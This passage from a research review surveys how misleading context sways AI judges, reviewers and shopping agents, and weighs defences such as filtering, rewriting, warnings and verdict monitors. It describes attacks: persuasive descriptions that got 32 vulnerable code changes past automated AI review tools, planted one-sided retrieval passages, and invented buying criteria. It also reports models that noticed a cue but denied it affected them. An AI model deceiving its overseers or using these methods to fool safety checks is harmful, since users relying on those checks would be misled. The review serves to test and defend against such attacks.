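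The models' answers suggest why. When warned that a check was missing, the model often looked for it and found it. An assurance gave it no reason to look. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it was mostly able to catch both. The result is more than a uniform shift up or down in the model's judgments, and it is bad for the purchasing manager because suppliers mostly send assurances.

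Liu and Gao also show why accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model defers to its sources. Qwen-plus already flagged most of the code, so a false alarm could hardly make it flag more. False assurances seemed to have no effect on the first set of functions, but on a later set they lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78%.

### Questions without a known answer

Many judgments, such as which of two job candidates is better, have no agreed answer. A tester can still check whether a cue sways the AI by adding it in favour of one option, then in favour of the other. If the cue is worthless as evidence, the verdict should be the same both times.

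Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested five families of models, with and without reasoning, on three tasks. In one task, a model chose which of two groups of people to save. The other two used existing questions about social stereotypes and everyday moral dilemmas. The cues included the user's preference, a supposed survey, an emotional appeal and a set of worked examples. For every case, the model answered without a cue, with a cue towards option A and with the matching cue towards option B.

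The cues shifted the models' choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 on stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the run without a cue changed the choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Testing cues in both directions shows whether a model is easier to push one way than the other. Suppose a model picks option B half the time without a cue, 80% of the time with a cue towards B and 40% of the time with a cue towards A. The cues have shifted its log-odds by 1.39 towards B and by 0.41 towards A. Blandfort and colleagues call the difference, 0.98 here, the asymmetry. (They add 0.5 to each count of answers before taking logarithms, because a model that picks B in eight runs out of eight would otherwise have infinite log-odds.) In the first two tasks, about 40% of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue, and so would have passed an ordinary bias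 test, had a statistically significant asymmetry.

Some cues backfired, with 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue task going against the cue, compared with 10.5% on stereotypes and almost none on everyday dilemmas. Asking the model about the cue did not reliably reveal this. In 78% of the backfiring trials that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

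Turning reasoning on did not make the models more sensitive to social pressure, and in the rescue task it made them much less sensitive. But it more than tripled the effect of worked examples in the first two tasks, apparently because the models treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. That is a reasonable reading, so not all of the 12 to 18 points should count as error. The models also had to pick one of two options, and Blandfort and colleagues removed the "unknown" answer from the stereotype questions. Cues can easily influence a forced choice between two similar options, so the same cues may have less effect when strong evidence favors one option.

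*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds two checks that also work without a known right answer. One changes the order of the findings, which shouldn't affect the model's judgment. The other compares the effect of two findings read together with the product of their separate effects. For example, if one study multiplies the odds of a claim by 4 and an otherwise identical study with the opposite result multiplies them by ¼, reading both should leave the odds unchanged.

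These checks all test consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. A model that trusted every study equally, however badly designed, could pass the checks on order and combination. A model that always chose option A would pass the test with worthless cues. The tester therefore also needs some cases where the evidence clearly ought to change the verdict.

### How a test can mislead

The misleading text used in a test can distort the result, because researchers usually have a language model write it, and such text may be unusually persuasive to other models. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, Amirshahi (2026) found that misleading documents written from scratch did consistently more damage than harmful documents that already existed. Tests built on generated text may therefore overstate the danger from ordinary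 bad sources, though not necessarily from an attacker, who can also use a language model. Zhou and colleagues checked a narrower concern, that their result depended on one model's style. When a second model rewrote the false claims for 600 questions, the flip rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed (63.8% and 63.0%).

A scoring method can make a model's judgment appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a change that did occur. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a dispute over whether much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid answer matching, where a program marks a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. A coarse scale can hide changes, since a model can shift its position considerably without its score moving from 2 to 3.

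Averages also hide flips, as the medical test and the experiments with nonsense filler showed. Shahriar and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected almost the same number of vulnerable files whether the author was a senior or a junior developer. Yet the author's identity changed its verdict on 27 files. It caught 12 of them only under the junior's name and the other 15 only under the senior's.

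Testing with a fixed set of attacks probably underestimates what a determined attacker could do. Liu and Gao describe how Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review tools by repeatedly refining the accompanying text, whereas blunt templates could backfire by raising suspicion. In the fact-checking experiment with 15 persuasion techniques, an attacker who could try them all had a similar advantage. A low flip rate on a published benchmark therefore measures resistance to an attacker who gets one try.

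The same selection effect can make a defence look more effective than it is. Liu and Gao found an instruction that raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose it. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

#### Models that miss the cue

A model can also look robust because it doesn't register the misleading material. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who expressed varying degrees of doubt about the science. On climate questions, strong scepticism made Llama 3.1 8B use almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen2.5 7B used somewhat more, and Mistral 7B didn't react. (A judge that scored the answers from 0 to 3 saw almost no change in any of them.)

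Cheon then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral held steady mainly because it failed to represent the user's doubt. Mistral began to react after five turns of mounting pressure. A model can also hold firm on one topic and weaken on another. With sceptical users, Llama defended climate science more firmly but rebutted vaccine myths less strongly.

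The internal evidence is at most suggestive. The classifier's 72% accuracy is still well above chance, so Mistral represented something about the user's attitude. When Cheon tried to change Llama's behaviour by altering the relevant activity, the result was not statistically significant. A user's unexplained doubt is hardly evidence about the climate, so not reacting to it was correct. The changes over longer conversations and between topics are a better reason for caution, and a tester can check for them without access to the model's internals.

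### The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) proposes a single score for how well a model's knowledge holds up under pressure. An interviewer model asks about a textbook concept, such as natural selection, over five turns. It asks for the main idea, an example and a checkable detail, then presents a plausible claim from an invented expert, and finally follows up on the response. The model under test gets a reference text, either in full or cut to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its length. Three other models grade the answers for accuracy and coherence. Baxi tested nine models on eight concepts.

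The order of the questions is a good idea. The first three turns establish whether the model knows the subject, so a later mistake is less likely to be plain ignorance. The score is much harder to defend:

score = (*H* × *R*) / (*A* + (1 − *S*))

*H* is the largest share of the text that Baxi can remove while accuracy stays at 0.7 or above, and *R* is how coherent the answers remain as the text shrinks. *A* is the accuracy of the model's less coherent answers, and *S* is the coherence of its answers that are at least slightly accurate. Because *A* is in the denominator, higher accuracy lowers the score. GPT-5 had an *A* of 0.982 and scored 0.534. With an *A* of 0.5 and everything else the same, it would have scored 0.85.

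The results show the same problem. Models that responded more accurately to the invented expert tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.82. Baxi reads this as proof that detecting errors is the key to robustness, but the negative correlation suggests the opposite. It was also negative for the other four turns. The three models labelled "robust" gave fluent but inaccurate answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 5.75% for the four labelled "brittle".

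Those labels also contradict Baxi's own cut-offs. A score of 0.30 or below counts as "brittle", but the lowest score in the study was 0.468. By those cut-offs, five models were robust and four were in the middle category.

The design would still have gaps if the formula were corrected. No human checked the grades. Baxi acknowledges that a model may go along with an invented expert out of politeness. The test also has no matching case with a real expert, so a model that dismissed every unfamiliar expert would do well on the fourth turn. Adding real but obscure experts would fix this with fairly little work. For now, the ranking is no basis for choosing a model, although the conversation format is worth reusing.

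### A minimum protocol

The following protocol combines the methods above. None of the studies ran all of it, and the numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Collect 200 flawed and 200 sound cases with known answers, from real records where possible. Set aside another 200 cases for developing attacks and defences. If a reviewer catches 90% of the flawed cases at first, a flip rate of 20% among them will have a margin of error of about 6 points.
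2. Prepare five versions of each case: the original, a neutral rewording, one with a worthless cue towards each of the two answers, and one with genuine evidence that should reverse the verdict. Keep the additions similar in length and position.
3. Have two people check every version without seeing the model's answers. Discard a case if they disagree about what the right verdict is, or about whether the cue is worthless.
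4. Run each version five times with the settings that the deployed system will use. Record the verdict, the stated probability, the reason given and any refusal.
5. Report flips in both directions next to the flips between repeated runs of the original. Add the targeted flip rate, the shift in log-odds, missed flaws, false alarms, *d′*, *c*, and the Brier score and calibration error for each version.
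6. Report how often the model both resists the worthless cues and accepts the genuine evidence in the same case. Show the worst-affected tenth of cases separately.
7. Let someone refine the misleading material against the model on the development cases, using more than one writer or generating model. Then freeze the material and run it once on the main set, attaching it first to every case and then only to the flawed ones.
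8. Before that final run, write down the largest acceptable number of extra missed flaws, based on what a missed flaw costs the user.

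## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

The most direct defence is to remove the misleading text before the model reads it. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this after using persuasive text to get 32 vulnerable code changes past two automated review tools. When they deleted the description that came with each change, the tools caught 16. When they also deleted the comments in the code and the programmer's notes on each saved version, the tools caught 12 more. The tools had also approved the last four without any persuasive text, so those approvals didn't depend on persuasion.

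Deleting only the description worked for 12 of 17 changes with Claude Code but for 4 of 15 with CodeRabbit. CodeRabbit runs text searches to confirm that a safeguard is present. In one case, the search found the safeguard's name in a comment the attacker had written, even though the program never used the safeguard.

The drawbacks of this defence are harder to judge. Reviewers normally learn what a change is for from its description, and the purpose may not be obvious from the code. Every change in the experiment reintroduced a known flaw, so the results don't show how many honest changes a reviewer would misread without descriptions. A description can also expose an attack. Claude Code approved one harmful change when it came without persuasive text, but rejected it when the description said the change added a protection that it actually removed.

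A project could keep both kinds of clue by running each review once with the accompanying text and once without it, then sending disagreements to a person. In this experiment, that would have flagged the 28 changes that passed because of their text, and about doubled the cost of each review.

### Rewriting and filtering documents

A shopping assistant can't delete the articles it relies on, but it can rewrite them to remove the slant and keep the product information. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* proposes this defence, called document sanitisation, as more effective against slanted product comparisons than the standard defences against prompt injection. In the supplier's file, "97% had no serious accident" and "3% had one" would become the same entry. But rewriting can't restore the third plant's figures, and it would erase an honest inspector's emphasis, which may be evidence.

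A filter can instead reject text that looks designed to persuade. The filter in *SCI-Defense* uses a language model to score a product description from 0 to 1 on each of five persuasive features. A description that plainly states one certificate should score low on appeals to authority, while one that piles up endorsements should score high. The score measures how the text is written, not whether it is true, so a description with one forged certificate could pass while one with five honestly earned certificates might be rejected.

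BiasDef, the filter that Wu and Saxena propose against one-sided passages, uses a different signal. To be effective, planted passages must match the question closely and lean strongly to one side. BiasDef works as follows:

1. The search system collects the 20 passages that best match the question. BiasDef gives each one a relevance score and a polarisation score, which measures how far it leans to one side.
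2. It tries different relevance cut-offs and picks the one at which the polarisation scores above and below the line differ most.
3. It discards every passage above the line and gives the model the five most relevant passages from the rest.

Suppose eight passages have relevance scores near 0.9 and all lean strongly in favour, while the other twelve score between 0.6 and 0.8 and have mixed views. The line falls between the two groups, and the eight most relevant passages are removed.

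On controversial questions, the BiasDef filter reduced the measured bias in answers by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3 8B, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. On two collections of narrower questions, the factors were 2.5 and 4.9. For more than 70% of the controversial questions, no planted passage reached the model. The filter added about half a second per question.

The filter sets a cut-off even when no one has attacked the collection, so it can discard good passages. Without an attack, the system's score for retrieving relevant passages fell by about an eighth, from 0.64 to 0.56. The loss could be greater where the best sources favor one side because the evidence does. An attacker could also write milder passages that are harder to separate from ordinary ones. Wu and Saxena reasonably reply that milder passages would also shift the answer less, but an attacker may be content with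 a small shift across many readers.

### Warning the model

Instead of removing text, an operator can tell the model to distrust it. Luo and colleagues instructed their shopping agent to cross-check its sources, to be suspicious of measures reported by only a few of them, and to rely on claims that several independent sources confirmed. They also tested source tagging, a defence of their own. These are the results against pages that promoted an invented buying criterion, with 160 runs behind each figure:

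| Defence | Attacker's product picked | Best product picked, under attack | Best product picked, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Sceptical instructions | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Source tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The sceptical instructions more than halved the attacker's success, but mostly because the agent chose a product less often. It named no top product in 22.5% of the attacked runs and 12.5% of the runs without an attack. The instructions did the most harm to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the attack had rarely fooled. Under these instructions, it picked the best product only 76.2% of the time even without an attack.

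Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a correct pick is worth 1, no pick is worth 0, and picking the attacker's product costs *L*. If a share *a* of all questions is under attack, the instructions change the average outcome by about:

*a* × (0.112 × *L* − 0.069) − (1 − *a*) × 0.138

(This counts the few picks of other products as 0.) The instructions are worth using when *L* is above about 1.8 if half of all questions are under attack, or above about 12 if only a tenth are. Buying the third-best power station is probably not twelve times as bad as getting no recommendation, but choosing a diving centre with faulty equipment could be.

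Source tagging takes fewer resources but is less effective. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages it finds as depending on that site. The agent must then not let a criterion decide the ranking if only such pages support it. This is sound because pages found by searching for an invented measure will all mention it, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the measure matters. Tagging prevented 8 of the attacker's 32 wins and caused no new ones.

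But the tags appeared in only 21.2% of the attacked runs, partly because the agent often found the attacker's pages in its first round of searches. When the attacker mentioned the criterion on two sites, tagging lowered the success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier studies that evaluated defences and found that almost none tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

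Telling a model to ignore information can also push it too far the other way. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set that aside and estimate how likely the outcome had been. In the four set-ups where Jhang formally tested for hindsight bias, the estimates were on average *lower* than those the same models gave without knowing the outcome. The cause is unclear, but it looks like overcorrection. Asking a model to check a particular claim may be safer than giving it a general warning. Liu and Gao's code reviewer refuted about three quarters of the false assurances when they asked it to check each one.

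### Deciding the criteria in advance

*LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* also proposes that users state their own criteria, and finds that this too works better than injection defences. An invented criterion works only if the model gives it some weight, and the model has none left to assign if the buyer has already set the weights.

The drawback is that a strict model would also ignore a real hazard that the buyer hadn't thought to list. The model could instead report any new criterion separately and leave the ranking unchanged until the buyer decides whether to include that criterion.

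Fixed criteria can also expose omissions. If the purchasing manager asks for last year's serious accidents at every plant, the third plant's row in the table will be empty, so the model no longer has to detect the gap by itself.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. This works because part of the error differs between guesses. If each estimate has a shared bias *b* and an independent random error of typical size σ, the typical error of an average of *n* estimates is:

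√(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

Averaging several estimates reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a supplier's self-rating raises every estimate of the supplier's safety by 20 points, and each estimate also has a random error of 10 points. A single estimate is typically off by 22.4 points, and the average of five is typically off by 20.5.

Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates in one response. These estimates are not independent, because the earlier ones are in the model's context when it writes the later ones. The effect on anchoring varied by model. When the prompt contained a random number, asking for five estimates lowered the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.

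Jhang preregistered 45 tests, some of the biases and others of this remedy, and confirmed an effect in 11. Only one effect clearly exceeded Jhang's preset threshold for a meaningful effect, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred and asked for its probability, the answer should have been near 100%, but the error was about 10 points larger with five estimates than with one. In three set-ups, the models also responded less to advice they had good reason to follow, which came from an informed, independent adviser.

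In a follow-up experiment, asking the model for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights to average estimates the model had already given changed those measures by less than 0.1. The harm therefore seems to come from the request disturbing the model's judgment rather than from the averaging.

Asking the model to structure its reasoning looks more promising. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, Jhang asked for the starting probability, then the shift due to the evidence, then the final estimate. The average error fell from 10.9 points to 6.4, while asking for five estimates without guidance raised it to 19.3. The pilot used only four problems per condition, and each problem stated the probabilities the model needed.

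### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons at length has more chances to notice that a file covers only two of the three plants it mentions. How much this helps depends on the kind of misleading material.

Reasoning seems most useful when the model can recognise that the material is irrelevant. In the experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, it removed most of the effect of irrelevant details, but relevant but inconclusive findings still misled most of the models. Blandfort and colleagues also found mixed results, with reasoning reducing the influence of social pressure on one task and greatly increasing the influence of worked examples.

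The evidence on anchoring is also mixed. Jhang cites two studies in which reasoning models were less anchored, but in one of them, the test by Huang and colleagues, the advantage over a strong ordinary model was small. Jhang also cites a study by Lou and Sun (2026) in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a model easier to mislead when the misleading text supplies a plausible premise, because the model may build on it. Such reasoning made two small models slightly more likely to accept rumours in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. It also tended to strengthen the effect of persuasive remarks in the 2025 test of mathematics graders. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a study of code checking in which more elaborate prompts led models to misjudge more code.

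Most of those results come from older or smaller models, but tests of newer ones haven't settled whether more reasoning helps. Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2026 and described the benefit of more reasoning as "selective rather than uniformly protective". More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original medical questions from 74.9% to 81.3%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's results showed that accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to resistance. RefusalBench, which tested older models, found no benefit from longer reasoning.

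### Checking the verdict afterwards

A majority vote, like an average, can't remove a shared error. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, neither a vote nor a small second reviewer stopped most of the rumours.

Hu and colleagues' own remedy, Grounded Monitor, asks whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. Reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers suggest that an airport has closed, but an official closure notice establishes it. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post as establishing the claim, merely suggesting it, counting against it, or irrelevant. The monitor then calculates how strongly the posts promote the claim:

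promotion = (establishing + suggesting − opposing) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

It limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. If five of seven posts suggest the claim, one opposes it and one is irrelevant, promotion is (5 − 1)/4 = 1 and the alarm goes off. The model under test then receives a warning before it judges the claim, and can now also answer "uncertain".

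The team tested four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, counting a response as correct if the model accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts kept the real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when they used invented ones.

These gains look less impressive given that a model that rejected every claim would have scored 66.4%, because two thirds of the claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% in the version with invented names, and lower with real names. The warning also told the models to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim, so much of the improvement may come from general caution.

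The monitor found an establishing post for 38.8% of the true claims and 6.3% of the rumours. Finding one is good evidence for a claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Finding none is weak evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.65 (61.2/93.7), so a judge who starts at 50% should drop only to about 40%. A rule that accepted a claim only when some post established it would be right 75% of the time on this set, but only 44% of the time if nine claims in ten were true.

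The scoring is a little unfair because it counts "uncertain" as an error when a claim is true, even if the posts don't settle the question. The more serious limit is that some conclusions need several pieces of evidence. Showing that a plane descended rapidly, for example, requires comparing altitude readings from different times. The monitor is much better suited to claims about a single fact, such as a death toll, than to a verdict on a supplier's overall risk.

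### Training for steadier answers

Developers can also try to build resistance into the model. Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues used against sycophancy and jailbreaks, aims to keep the model's log-odds for a claim the same when someone adds material *m* to the context *c*:

*L*(*c* + *m*) − *L*(*c*) = 0

Training the model to keep its answer the same is right only if the addition *m* has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with a user's unsupported opinion or a supplier's worthless self-rating. It would be wrong for a regulator's audit, which a model trained only on worthless additions might also learn to ignore. A better training set would pair each worthless addition with a genuine correction of similar length and tone, and the model would be trained to change its answer in response to the correction. Someone has to decide how much weight each correction deserves, so these examples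 take much more work to produce than ones where the answer stays the same. The developer also has to test whether the model still accepts a user's objection when the user is right.

### Discarding context or adding to it

The medical test by Zhou and colleagues shows how much accuracy a model could lose by ignoring everything added to a question. When the added text included the truth as well as falsehoods, average accuracy on a large collection of expert-level questions rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, even though 25.5% of the initially correct answers flipped to wrong ones. A model that ignored the added text would have avoided these flips, which lowered accuracy by roughly 12 points, but it would also have missed the corrections to wrong answers, which raised accuracy by roughly 20.

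The other remedies involve the same trade-off. Deleting a description can hide a contradiction between the text and the code, and BiasDef removes some of the most relevant passages. When Xu asked judges to list the evidence on each side, GPT-5.6 Terra overlooked fewer conflicts but also reported more that did not exist. Researchers can easily miss these drawbacks if they test a defence only on attacks.

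Adding evidence avoids much of this problem. In the CFA Institute's study of investment scores, the most effective remedy was to give the model both the positive and the negative description of the same figures, which discards no information. The purchasing manager could similarly require every supplier to provide the same accident figures for every plant, and check them against the regulator's register. This takes more time and helps only with questions the manager has thought to ask, so the model should still be able to report a hazard that isn't on the form.
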